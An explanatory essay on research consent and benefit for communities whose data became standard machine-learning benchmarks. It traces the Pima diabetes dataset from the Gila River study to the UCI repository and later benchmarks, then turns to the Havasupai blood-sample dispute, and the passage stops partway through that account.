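# Consent and benefit for communities whose data became standard AI benchmarks

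## Benchmarks, research consent and source communities

Machine learning researchers compare their methods on shared datasets called benchmarks. Some benchmarks describe a particular community, such as the residents of a reservation or the speakers of one language. In many cases, doctors or linguists gathered the data for their own purposes, sometimes decades before computer scientists began to use them, and the people in the records never learned of the second use. The debate is about whether these people consented to that use in any meaningful sense and whether they should benefit from it. Computer science and research ethics each offer part of an answer, but the two fields developed separately, and participants in the debate use terms from both.

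### Training data, evaluation data and shared tests

In machine learning, a program works out the rule for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing it. The result is a model, in effect a long formula that turns an input into a prediction. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 past pneumonia patients, each giving the patient's age, temperature, blood oxygen and whether they were back in hospital within a month. A researcher sets aside 200 records as evaluation data and uses the other 800 as training data. The program adjusts the formula until its predictions fit the outcomes in the training data. The researcher then runs the finished model on the evaluation data, with the outcomes hidden, and counts the correct predictions. If 160 are correct, the model scores 80%.

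Some records are held back for testing because a program could get all 800 training cases right simply by storing them, and it would then have nothing to go on with a new patient, number 1,001. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine learning datasets, compares training data to a student's study guide and test data to the final exam.

Now suppose a researcher at another hospital reports 85% with a different method. The method may be better, or the patients may have been easier to predict. To find out, the two researchers have to run both methods on the same records, split the same way and scored by the same measure. A benchmark allows this comparison by giving researchers a fixed dataset and task on which to score different methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its parts as a problem to solve, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric,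 and a public leaderboard. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the dataset as its shared standard for comparison. Some datasets become canonical, meaning that researchers, teachers and reviewers expect to see them by default.

AI benchmarking owes a good deal to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military agency that paid for much early AI research. DARPA had heard many ambitious promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work it supported, set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, by the late 1980s the agency wanted a way to see whether anyone was making progress. It adopted what researchers call the Common Task Framework, in which competitors use public data to build models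 for a concrete problem and are scored on data they have not seen. Bill Highleyman had already outlined much of this idea in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwriting, and sent his dataset to other researchers by post.

A test score is informative about new cases only if the model had no access to the evaluation data, those data are independent draws from the population the new cases will come from, and there are enough of them for the comparison being made. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, gives a bound on the gap between test score and true performance that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test records. For 200 patients, one over the square root is about 0.07, or seven percentage points, so a method that scores 83% may be no better than one that scores 80%. Popular test sets are also reused for tens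 of thousands of evaluations, and because researchers keep whichever method did best on the test, the winning score tends to overstate true performance.

The condition about populations matters for the source community, the people a dataset describes or was collected from. A score on one community's records estimates how well a method predicts for that community. Researchers who treat the score as a measure of the method in general are also assuming that it predicts about as well for other communities.

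A benchmark is also useful only while it stays the same. If thirty patients ask to leave the hospital's dataset and the hospital deletes their records, new scores can no longer be compared directly with old ones. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep the dataset unchanged, even though people in it may change their minds about being included.

### Training a product, scoring a method, teaching a class

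Somebody who objects that "AI is using our data" might mean several different things, and the moral questions differ with the use.

When an organisation deploys a system trained on people's data, the moral questions are mostly about consequences: how often the system is wrong, whom the errors affect, and who earns money from it. Since 2017 the German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used accent recognition software in asylum cases. The office does not disclose the software's data, but the artist Pedro Oliveira traced the probable source to two databases of Arabic telephone conversations at the University of Pennsylvania. Ciston reports that in 2019 the software had an error rate of 20 percent and the office had deployed it 9,883 times. If Oliveira is right, people whose phone calls ended up in a university's database helped to build a tool that officials now use on other speakers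 of Arabic. Ciston calls the people in a dataset "data subjects" and the people affected by the resulting model "data subjectees".

Scoring has far fewer traceable effects. A researcher might run ten algorithms on the records, report which did best and discard all ten models. No member of the source community suffers a wrong decision or gets better treatment as a result. The researcher benefits, because colleagues take little notice of a new algorithm until it beats the best earlier score on some benchmark. Any complaint must be that people gave their data for one purpose and strangers used it for another. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs people who come to no harm, and much of the argument about consent depends on that question.

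Students use the Pima dataset, diabetes records from a reservation in Arizona, as an exercise because the file is small and the answers are well known. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) mention in *Data and its (dis)contents* that it has been used thousands of times as a "toy" task. Nobody learns anything new about diabetes this way, and almost any table of numbers would do as well, so scientific need is a poor defence for using these records. The direct effect on anyone is also slight. It seems to matter more that thousands of beginners may see a people's name attached to a disease, with no explanation of how the records came to exist.

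In practice, these uses overlap. A file posted for scoring can be used in a course the next year, and a company can train a product on it unless a law or licence forbids this.

### Consent, review boards and the Common Rule

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves. In the United States, researchers must explain a study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for Congress. A review board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would not be practical without it.

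An ethics review board, called an institutional review board in the United States, examines a study before it begins and can demand changes or refuse it. Under the regulation, as given in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other tie to the institution. The board compares the risks to subjects with the expected benefits, but it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A finding that changes how officials treat a whole people could fall under that exclusion.

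The Common Rule, a regulation shared by HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies, sets these requirements. It dates from 1991, and a 2017 revision changed it substantially. It applies to research that those bodies conduct or support, though HHS notes that many institutions choose to follow it for all their research on people. The rule defines a "human subject" as a living individual, so it has no general requirement that researchers ask a community for permission. It does leave in force any tribal law that gives people additional protection.

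De-identified data are records from which someone has removed names and other direct identifiers. Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable if the researcher can readily ascertain whose it is, and research on non-identifiable information falls outside the rule. Some commentators think this definition of "identifiable" is too narrow, because AI and other new techniques make it easier to work out whose record it is without a name. Regulators partly anticipated this problem in the 2017 revision, which requires them to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

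Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. HHS guidance from 2018 covers the reuse of both earlier research data and material collected outside research, such as medical records. Since the 2017 revision of the Common Rule, researchers who want to keep identifiable data for later studies have been able to ask for broad consent, in which people agree in advance to a wide range of future research within stated limits.

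These definitions allow a medical study to turn into a benchmark without anyone breaking the Common Rule. For example, a doctor might examine patients with their consent and a board's approval. The doctor's own analysis remains research on human subjects even after the names are removed, because the doctor obtained the data by interacting with the patients. The doctor's institution then posts the table, without names, in a public repository, and a computer scientist downloads it. The computer scientist has had no contact with the patients and cannot readily tell who they are. The second study therefore has no human subjects under the rule and requires neither consent nor review. Even a table that did identify people could qualify for an exemption if it was already publicly available. The guidance sensibly recommends that institutions not let investigators decide for themselves that research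 on coded data involves no human subjects, but another official applying the same definitions would often reach the same conclusion.

This is not necessarily an oversight, because the rule mainly protects individuals from physical risk and exposure. A table without names carries no physical risk and, if the de-identification holds, little risk of exposure. Requiring fresh consent for every reuse would also stop a lot of harmless and useful work, since many of the original patients would be impossible to find. But people may care about things other than exposure, such as what a study is for or what it implies about their relatives.

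US policy may be moving towards less review, although the Congressional Research Service asks whether the protections suffice when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a possible Common Rule revision that would expand exemptions for certain low-risk research. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and board oversight at the proposal stage. Neither description includes a plan to bring de-identified records under review.

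### Four kinds of source community

If individual consent does not cover later uses, one option is to ask the community, but the groups called communities vary widely in whether there is anyone to ask.

Some source communities are peoples with their own governments. A federally recognised tribe in the United States has a governing body that can make law and require researchers to apply for permission before they work on the tribe's land, so researchers know whom to ask. The Havasupai, whose dispute over blood samples shaped much of this debate, are one such tribe. Some members may still disagree with their government's decision.

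Language communities are loosely organized. Speakers of Arabic live under many governments, and no institution can consent for all of them. A smaller language may have a council or broadcaster that most speakers trust, and its approval would matter, but it probably would not be legally binding. Each speaker can agree to a recording of their own voice, but it is much less clear who could agree on behalf of the language, which belongs equally to speakers who were not recorded.

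People with the same illness or disability often don't know one another, and some don't want the label. Many conditions have patient associations, and researchers can learn a lot by asking them which uses of the data would seem offensive or frightening. But an association represents only the people who joined it, who may be an unusual minority of those with the condition, so it can't give permission on everyone's behalf.

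Finally, some groups exist only because someone collected data about their members. Paullada and colleagues recount that in 2014, researchers at Duke University used footage from eight campus surveillance cameras to make a dataset of people walking past, without their consent. These people had no representatives to consent for them as a group, so the researchers could only have asked each person individually, and should have done so before collecting the data. The labels used to group people can also harm them. ImageNet, a large collection of pictures for testing image recognition, sorted photographs of people into categories that included racial slurs.

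A dataset can fit several of these descriptions. The women in the Pima dataset belong to a people with its own government, and researchers studied that people because so many of its members had diabetes. The dataset also uses a name for them that is not the people's own. The choice of description affects who seems entitled to speak. A patient association and a tribal council might give different answers about the same records, and only the council could claim to answer as a government.

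A general duty to get the community's permission would be workable for a tribe but almost meaningless for the passers-by at Duke. It also comes too late for many existing benchmarks, which have been public for years and copied around the world. Most of their users had no part in collecting the data and could not have asked for permission at the time. The remaining question is what anyone owes a community whose data have become a standard tool for people it never met.

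## How diabetes records from the Gila River reservation became a standard test

The Pima dataset came out of a long medical study on a reservation in Arizona. Joanna Radin, a historian of medicine at Yale, learned of its use outside medicine by accident. Radin (2017) recounts in *Digital Natives* that a mathematician was helping the electricity company Con Edison predict underground fires that could blow the covers off manholes in New York. The mathematician needed ready-made data to test the prediction algorithms, and mentioned "Pima" as one of the free datasets. Radin knew the word as medical researchers' name for a people with an extremely high rate of diabetes, and set out to learn how their records had ended up in a project about electric cables.

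### The river and the diabetes study

The people at Gila River call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People. The name "Pima" seems to come from a misunderstanding. In the usual account, Spanish settlers in the early 1600s asked them who they were and mistook their answer, which meant "I don't know", for a name.

For centuries the Akimel O'odham farmed near what is now Phoenix, using irrigation canals up to 10 feet deep and 30 feet wide. The United States established their reservation in 1859. In the 1870s and 1880s, non-Native farmers upstream built dams and diverted the Gila River, and the reservation lost most of the water its farms needed. The anthropologist Frank Russell, who came in 1901 to study the community and collect objects, wrote to his employer, "These people are starving so that I am getting specimens". Some of the specimens were farming tools that had become useless when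 the river dried up. Around the same time, the anthropologist Aleš Hrdlička reported only one case of diabetes in the population.

Over the next forty years there was famine, and the government sent canned and processed food. Tribal members have argued that diabetes spread because people could no longer farm and had to live on this food. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed a different explanation, the "thrifty genotype". He suggested that peoples who had often gone hungry had evolved genes that helped them through famines but made them ill once food was plentiful. The two explanations are compatible, since a genetic tendency could have stayed harmless until the diet changed. But the tribal members' explanation draws attention to what other people did to the river, while Neel's draws attention to the bodies of the people who got sick.

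In 1963, researchers from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) surveyed arthritis at Gila River and found far more diabetes than they expected. Two years later, the NIH and the Indian Health Service started a study of diabetes there. They asked every resident aged five or over to come for an examination about every two years, in return for medical care and, by the 1990s, small payments. The examination included a glucose tolerance test, in which the patient takes a measured dose of sugar and a laboratory checks their blood sugar level two hours later. The researchers planned to stay for ten years, but the study ran for more than forty. In a 1996 government pamphlet, Clifton Bogardus, one of the study's leaders, said that scientists had studied "well over 90 percent" of the people on the reservation at least once.

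These records were unusually valuable because they came from repeated examinations of the same people, which are expensive and rare. A single survey can show how many people have diabetes, but researchers who examine the same woman in 1970, 1972 and 1974 can also learn what her body was like before she developed it.

### From patient records to a table

William Knowler and three other researchers from the study used the records in this way in a 1981 paper on the incidence of diabetes, meaning the rate of new cases. They needed people whom doctors had examined at least twice, and they had 3,137. They calculated rates by age and sex, adjusted them to the white population in the 1970 census, and also compared people by body mass index, a measure of weight for height. They concluded that the results were consistent with Neel's hypothesis. People who had agreed to join a diabetes study would probably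 have recognised this as the research they had agreed to.

The next use of the data, in 1988, combined medicine and computer science. Jack Smith and four colleagues tested ADAP, an early neural network, which learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. They used it to forecast from one examination whether a woman would develop diabetes within five years, and a good forecast could have helped doctors. Knowler was one of the colleagues, so a leading member of the diabetes study was still involved in how the data were used.

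According to Radin, the 1988 paper gave four reasons for choosing this population. The reservation's borders made its members easy to identify, the NIH had studied them continuously since 1965, the World Health Organization had standardised the criteria for diagnosis, and other researchers already knew and trusted the data. The last three are ordinary reasons to prefer one medical study to another. Radin is most critical of the first, because it treats the reservation as a laboratory when its border is a political one that the US government drew for its own purposes.

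Smith and colleagues kept only women aged 21 or over. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that they also excluded any examination less than a year before the onset of diabetes, because such cases might be too easy to forecast. In three quarters of these examinations, the diagnosis had come within six months. The researchers trained ADAP on 576 cases and tested it on the other 192.

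These 768 cases are the Pima dataset. Each row records eight measurements and an outcome for one woman. The file came with a short description by its donor, Vincent Sigillito, which is reproduced in his *diabetes* (2014), an entry on the public data repository OpenML. The table below takes its averages from that entry and its missing values from *Medical-informed machine learning*, a paper that uses the dataset as a case study. The paper reports missing values as shares, which are converted here into numbers of women.

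| Column | Average in the file | Missing values recorded as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pregnancies | 3.8 | none |
| Blood glucose after two hours | 120.9 | 5 (0.65%) |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 69.1 | 35 (4.55%) |
| Skin fold thickness on the upper arm | 20.5 | 227 (29.56%) |
| Blood insulin after two hours | 79.8 | 374 (48.70%) |
| Body mass index | 32.0 | 11 (1.43%) |
| Diabetes pedigree function | 0.5 | none |
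| Age | 33.2 | none |

The pedigree function scores a woman's family history of diabetes. It takes account of which relatives had the disease, from parents and siblings to grandparents, aunts, uncles and first cousins, and gives more weight to those who share more of her genes. In the 1980s it was a substitute for a DNA test. Radin objects that the score devalues the Akimel O'odham's own understanding of kinship, which extends across the community and includes animals and landscapes. This objection seems a little unfair, since the formula is only meant to estimate shared genes. The function raises a more practical problem for consent, because each woman's row summarizes her relatives' diagnoses, and she could not have given permission for all of them.

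The outcome column also causes confusion. ADAP's task was to forecast diabetes in women who did not yet have it, but the file's description defines the value 1 as "tested positive for diabetes", and many later users have understood the task as diagnosis. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, presents it this way, while *Medical-informed machine learning* gives the outcome as a diagnosis within five years. The study's criterion for diabetes was blood glucose of at least 200 milligrams per decilitre two hours after the sugar. Two-hour glucose is also one of the eight columns, so if the task were diagnosis, the table would already contain the answer.

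### The gift to the UCI repository

In the 1980s machine learning researchers had no common place to find data. David Aha, then a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), had heard several people at conferences call for one, and in 1987 he and some fellow students started the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Aha asked for every dataset he had read about in publications and announced the collection once it had around 25. There was no web yet, so researchers fetched the files by FTP, an early system for copying files between computers. Pat Langley, who encouraged Aha, wrote in a 1988 editorial that machine learning was lucky to be able to study "nature" and "nurture" by experiment, and looked forward to standard databases that would make this easier.

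Some donors attached conditions, especially to medical data. Aha recalled that they wanted users to cite the data accurately. The donors of heart disease records from the Cleveland Clinic, which arrived in 1988, mainly wanted proper credit for themselves and their funders. They considered the patients sufficiently protected because the records no longer had names on them. On its home page, the repository thanks "the donors and creators of the databases", meaning the researchers.

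The repository received the Pima file on 9 May 1990. Its donor, Sigillito, worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University and was not an author of the 1988 paper. However, he co-wrote a 1989 paper on neural networks with L. Hutton and R. S. Johannes. Johannes was an author of the 1988 paper and had worked on ADAP, and Sigillito probably got the file through him. Sigillito also sponsored Aha's postdoctoral position at Johns Hopkins in the early 1990s, and Radin thinks this connection explains how the data reached UCI.

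So the records seem to have passed between people who knew each other, each with a respectable reason for sharing them. Radin does not mention anyone asking the community. The description lists the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, the part of the NIH that ran the study, as the "original owners", and mentions the community only as a population that "lives near Phoenix". The donation came a year before the Common Rule, which would probably have allowed it anyway because the table left out individuals' names, though it kept the name of their people.

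### What a score on this file shows

Of the 768 women, 268 developed diabetes and 500 did not. A program that ignores all eight measurements and always predicts "no diabetes" is therefore right 65% of the time. ADAP scored 76% on its 192 test cases, which is about 146 correct answers, compared with roughly 125 for a program that always predicts "no diabetes".

ADAP was more useful than its small lead in accuracy suggests. It recognised 76% of the women who would develop diabetes (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 76% of those who would not (its specificity). At those rates it would have found 204 of the 268 future cases in the whole file, with 120 false alarms. The program that always guesses "no" finds none of the 268, so it would be useless to a doctor despite its 65% accuracy.

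A test on 192 people is also imprecise. The standard error of a 76% score is the square root of 0.76 × 0.24 / 192, or about three percentage points, so ADAP's true accuracy on similar women could easily have been anywhere from 70% to 82%. Sigillito's file on OpenML comes with scores for some very simple methods, which fall in the same range. Naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each column as if the columns were independent, gets 76%. A "decision stump", which predicts from one question about one column, gets 73%. The file is barely large enough to show any lead ADAP may have over the decision stump.

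The file also contains zeros that cannot be real, since no living person has a blood pressure or body mass index of zero. Somebody who prepared the data evidently entered 0 where a measurement was missing, yet the description that came with the file states that no values are missing. The table above shows 652 such zeros in total. Since 374 women have no insulin reading, at most 394 of the 768 can have a complete record. The false zeros also lower the averages. The average insulin level is 79.8 across the whole file, but about 156 among the 394 women with a real reading.

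The 1995 paper *Cost-Sensitive Classification* used the file, among others, to test an algorithm that decides which medical tests are worth paying for. The insulin test was the most expensive, at $22.78 if it was the patient's first blood test, and the glucose test cost $17.61. The paper described the data as having no missing values, but nearly half the women's insulin values had been typed in to fill gaps. For those women, the algorithm was deciding whether to pay for a test result that the data did not contain.

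Statisticians noticed the problem around the same time. The current manual for mlbench, a collection of test data in the programming language R, calls the zeros "physical impossibilities" (*PimaIndiansDiabetes*, 2026), cites work from 1995 and 1996 on them, and offers a corrected version next to the original. But the original remained in use in some places. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) kept only the nonzero values but reported 768 samples, the number before any were removed. *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (May 2025) used a copy from the data science site Kaggle and warned readers that the file still contained literal zeros.

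Some reported scores are suspiciously high. Yildirim (2022) uploaded a processed copy of the data, *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset*, to OpenML with a note reporting an accuracy of 92.86%. That equals 143 out of 154, and 154 is a fifth of the file, a common size for a test set. Such a jump usually has more to do with how someone prepared the data than with the method. For example, if a researcher fills each missing insulin value with the average for women who had the same outcome, the filled-in values indicate which women developed diabetes, including those in the test set. Whatever the cause here, comparing 93% with 76% shows little about which method is better.

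These figures all come from adult women in one community who were examined decades ago, so the file can't be used to test whether a method works for men. The 35% figure is also not the rate at which women at Gila River develop diabetes, because Smith and colleagues selected cases by rules that suited their experiment. The file is reasonable for checking that a new program is not broken, since a program that can't beat 65% probably has a bug. But a score on it is weak evidence that one good method is better than another, and even weaker evidence that either would help a patient.

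### Why researchers kept using it

Aha told Radin that people liked the dataset because the topic seemed important and the file was not too big. It was free, and its columns were easy to understand. It was all numbers in a table, which suited the algorithms of the time. The gaps in the data also appealed to people because real data have gaps too. Radin found that people had viewed its page at UCI about 90,000 times by 2015 and nearly 260,000 times by March 2017.

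Much of the later use of the records had little to do with diabetes. The manhole project used them only to test and tune algorithms before applying them to data about cables. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* used them to test whether a program given only two columns of numbers can tell which one influences the other. The women's ages were useful here because the right answer is obvious, since age can affect blood pressure but not the other way around. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have also used the file, with age as the sensitive characteristic. Ethnicity would not have worked because it is the same for every woman in the file.

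Once enough people had used the dataset, it had an advantage over newer and better ones, because a researcher who wants to compare a method with twenty earlier papers needs the data those papers used. *A Unified Three-Stage Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Detection, Subtype Discrimination* (May 2026) used another dataset for its main analysis and added the Pima records only for comparison, as the "canonical reference point". This gives later researchers another result to compare with, which is another reason to use the Pima records.

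Researchers can test a method on these women's records without choosing to, because the OpenML entry for Sigillito's file is labeled as part of several benchmark suites, which are bundles of datasets that researchers run together. Someone who uses a whole suite may not read the list of datasets in it. On OpenML, a run is one method, with one choice of settings, applied to the data. The site shows about 131,700 runs on the most popular version of the task and about 67,000 on the next. Users have defined 50 tasks for the file, including one to predict the women's ages, which nobody has run. Only 107 people have downloaded the file by hand from its OpenML page.

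The Pima dataset is old and small, but newer research also relies on heavily reused datasets. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues measured this reuse in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They used data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their tasks and datasets, and followed each research community, such as the one working on image classification, from 2015 to 2020. For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and close to 1 if nearly everyone uses the same one. In most communities, use became concentrated on fewer datasets over these years, with language processing as the main exception. Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks, as the manhole project did. By June 2021, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the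 uses they counted.

These numbers describe how researchers behave and don't directly concern consent, but they suggest that one donor's decision can have very large effects. If a whole field relies on a handful of datasets, a mistake about permission in one of them will spread to thousands of papers by people who had no part in the mistake and no obvious reason to check for it.

Machine learning researchers had their own complaint about the repository long before historians took an interest in it. Aha recalled that at a 1995 workshop the Italian computer scientist Lorenza Saitta "passionately decried" its effects. Saitta argued that it let people publish dull papers in which they changed an existing algorithm slightly and reported a slightly better score. Saitta and Filippo Neri developed the criticism in a 1998 paper, *Learning in the "Real World"*, which drew on their work in medicine,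 molecular biology and industrial repairs. In their experience, the designers of a learning system usually had in mind themselves, some data and perhaps an expert, but almost never the person who would use the system. Saitta and Neri wanted that person to help develop it.

Radin finds this close to the view among scholars of Indigenous studies that the people research concerns should have a part in it. The resemblance is real but limited, because Saitta and Neri were worried about bad science. Their objection would stand even if all 768 women had signed a form allowing any use of their records, and a brilliant paper that used the records without permission would satisfy them while leaving the question of consent open. The repository also has a good defence against the scientific charge. Before it existed, researchers often tested their methods on data that nobody else could get, and readers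 had to take the results on trust.

### The UCI copy disappears

The UCI repository no longer offers the Pima dataset. Radin found it there in March 2017, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists it as "now unavailable" in 2022, so it disappeared between those dates. Paullada and colleagues wrote in December 2020 that the dataset "currently lives" at UCI, which might narrow the period, but they were summarising Radin and may not have checked again. The mlbench manual also notes that the data no longer seem to be there. None of these sources gives a reason. The dates are equally consistent with a request from the institute, an objection from the community, or doubts at UCI about its right to distribute the file.

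The removal has done little to limit access to the data. An account in the repository's name had already put a copy on Kaggle in 2016, and many researchers now get the file there. Georgetown University's computer science department hosts the original description, the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990). Machine Learning Mastery's *Machine Learning Datasets*, a collection of files for a popular series of programming tutorials, also includes the records. Its stated purpose is to keep the tutorials from depending on "unreliable third parties".

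Some copies have acquired licences. Yildirim's is marked CC0, which means the owner gives up all rights in a work and lets anyone use it for anything. But Yildirim got the data from UCI, which got them from Sigillito, and the description names a government institute as the original owner. Uploaders can give up only their own rights in whatever they added. The older OpenML entry is labelled more carefully, with only the words "Publicly available", which describe the data's status but don't give permission to use them. TorchUncertainty, a current software package for measuring how certain a model is, downloads the file automatically and advises users to check the licence themselves (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.tabular.pima_diabetes*).

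New papers still assume that someone else has dealt with consent. In *Improving diabetes disease patients classification using stacking ensemble method*, Reza combined the Pima records with new ones from a diabetes hospital in Pabna, Bangladesh. The paper gives a full account of how the Bangladeshi patients consented. The researchers explained the study's risks, benefits and aims, told people they were free to refuse, and collected signed forms. For the women at Gila River, the paper notes that the data are "a well-known secondary dataset" and so need no ethical approval. Approval is probably unnecessary under rules like the Common Rule, but that is because the records have no names, not because many others have used them.

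A few users of the data do mention the problem. *Medical-informed machine learning* notes that ethical concerns have emerged about how the data were collected, but uses the data anyway because so much is already known about them.

The institute that ran the original study has become more cautious with newer data. *Secular trends and determinants of ad libitum energy intake*, a paper on how much people ate in a research setting between 1999 and 2020, states that its datasets are "not readily available" because the participants included Indigenous Americans from the Southwest. Anyone who wants the data has to write to a named person at the institute. By contrast, a file about people from the same region went onto a public server in 1990, and anyone could download it.

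### The exclusion from BeyondArena

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark for tabular data with a rule against datasets that raise ethical concerns. Under that rule, the researchers excluded Boston Housing, an old dataset of house prices with a column based on the share of Black residents in each neighbourhood. They also asked readers to report other problem cases. They included the Pima dataset among the 51 they accepted, under the name "diabetes".

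A year later, in June 2026, the project's developers dropped the Pima dataset when they introduced a larger benchmark, BeyondArena, in *Beyond IID*. They looked at 1,128 datasets, selected 142, and re-examined all 51 from the earlier benchmark, removing only two of those. The other dataset they removed, about steel processing, was too easy, since every model got a perfect score. The developers say they now also exclude a dataset if "data subjects or data creators" have asked machine learning researchers not to use it, and they give the Pima dataset as their example, citing Radin.

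Radin reports no such request, but describes trying to find out what the community thinks. In 2015 Radin wrote to the head of the Gila River committee that controls permission for research, with a recommendation from a trusted colleague, and got no answer. Non-Indigenous health workers with long ties to the community did not respond either. About ten years earlier, people from both groups had given interviews to Rachel Winer, a Yale undergraduate. Radin respects the silence and points out that the community was within its rights under a research ordinance it had passed in 2009.

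BeyondArena may be referring to this part of the article. Radin suggests that the silence could be a form of "refusal", the anthropologist Audra Simpson's term for Indigenous people's decisions not to give researchers what they ask for. This reading is plausible, but it is Radin's, and the community declined only an interview with a historian. People can refuse an interview because they are tired of researchers, busy, or uninterested in the subject, and none of these reasons amounts to asking computer scientists to stop using the data.

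The closest thing to an official complaint in the article is testimony that Richard Narcia, then the community's lieutenant governor, gave to a US Senate committee in 2000. Narcia spoke of losing "direct control over intervention in and treatment of serious diseases". Radin connects this with the spread of the data, and the two may well be related, but the words Radin quotes are about medical care, not machine learning or the UCI repository.

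There may have been a request. The institute counts as a "data creator" in the developers' sense, and if it or the community had written privately to UCI, that would explain both the missing entry and the statement in *Beyond IID*. But the developers cite no letter or announcement, and elsewhere in the paper they give a simpler and accurate account, that they removed the dataset because of ethical concerns Radin had raised in 2017.

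The developers could justify removing the file without a request from the Akimel O'odham. It was one of 51, small and badly documented, and other diabetes data can easily replace it. Keeping it would have given another generation of researchers a reason to download it. Claiming that there was a request will lead readers to believe that the Akimel O'odham have taken a position on the dataset. As far as the published record shows, they have not. Decades of decisions about the data were made without them, and it makes little sense to correct that by attributing to them a decision they may never have made.

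## What consent covers: the Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people in Arizona, most of whom live in Supai, a village at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Unlike the Akimel O'odham, they complained publicly when researchers reused blood samples they had given for a diabetes study. The samples were never an AI benchmark, but the tribe's dispute with Arizona State University (ASU) produced unusually good evidence of what donors signed, what researchers told them and what happened to the samples afterwards. This makes their case a better test of ideas about consent than the Pima dataset.

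### A request for help with diabetes

In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an Arizona State University (ASU) anthropologist who had worked in Supai since 1963, for help with an epidemic of diabetes. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reports that half of the women and 45% of the men had the disease. Some people had lost limbs, and others had to leave the canyon for dialysis. Martin brought in Therese Markow, an ASU geneticist. Researchers had recently reported a link between a gene variant and diabetes in the people they called Pima, and a similar link in the Havasupai might have shown who was most at risk.

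Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the tribe probably would not be interested, but left the possibility open. She prepared a grant application on schizophrenia in the tribe almost immediately, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The application put the rate of the illness among the Havasupai at 7%, seven times the national rate. Specialists later told Phoenix New Times, for its 2004 investigation *Indian Givers*, that they knew of no study behind this figure. In the spring of 1990 the Tribal Council approved a project on diabetes. On 1 May a charity for research on schizophrenia and depression awarded Markow $92,880, and nobody told the council.

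The researchers began taking blood that summer. More than 100 donors signed a one-page form headed "Medical Genetics at Havasupai", which gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Kevin Zuerlein, a young psychiatrist who collected the samples, recalled telling donors that the project was about diabetes. He also recalled using a scripted line that gave diabetes, schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. Floranda Uqualla, who recruited donors in the village, recalled telling people that giving blood would help them and that "we might get a cure", according to a New York Times report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010).

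After the clinic closed for the day, Zuerlein went through more than 100 medical files looking for signs of schizophrenia, at Markow's request and without the tribe's permission. He found nothing unusual.

From 1991 to 1994, a graduate student named Daniel Benyshek collected most of the blood and asked for consent only orally. Drabiak-Syed reports that donors were reluctant to sign forms and that Benyshek didn't know he needed them to. He told donors that the laboratory would check their blood sugar and look inside some of their cells, by which he meant a genetic test related to diabetes. He did not mention schizophrenia because he did not know it was part of the project. Markow, however, said that Benyshek had given her dozens of signed forms, which she lost when she moved to another university.

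The researchers had different agreements with different Havasupai donors. Someone who gave blood in 1990 probably signed a broadly worded form and may have heard the word "schizophrenia" once, while someone who gave blood in 1993 probably signed nothing and heard only about diabetes.

### The other studies

The genetic research on diabetes ended quickly. In November 1991 Markow published a paper reporting too little genetic variation among the Havasupai to explain who got the disease. Donors did get their own blood sugar results, and about a dozen women had spent a summer at ASU taking classes on nutrition. Martin thought the project was over.

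The samples stayed in use for another decade. Markow's doctoral student Chris Armstrong worked on schizophrenia, and says that in about 1993 she told him to hide this from Rex Tilousi, a tribal leader who was visiting the laboratory. Markow denies it. Armstrong is not a neutral witness, because he had fallen out with her after a freezer failure destroyed many of the cells he was growing from the blood. However, Tilousi separately gave Phoenix New Times the same account of the visit.

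Markow also sent samples to other researchers, including some at Stanford and at a pharmaceutical company. Many of them wanted to trace the tribe's origins by comparing its DNA with other populations'. None asked the tribe or a review board for permission. At least two laboratories received vials with donors' names on them, although the researchers had promised that no names would appear on the stored blood.

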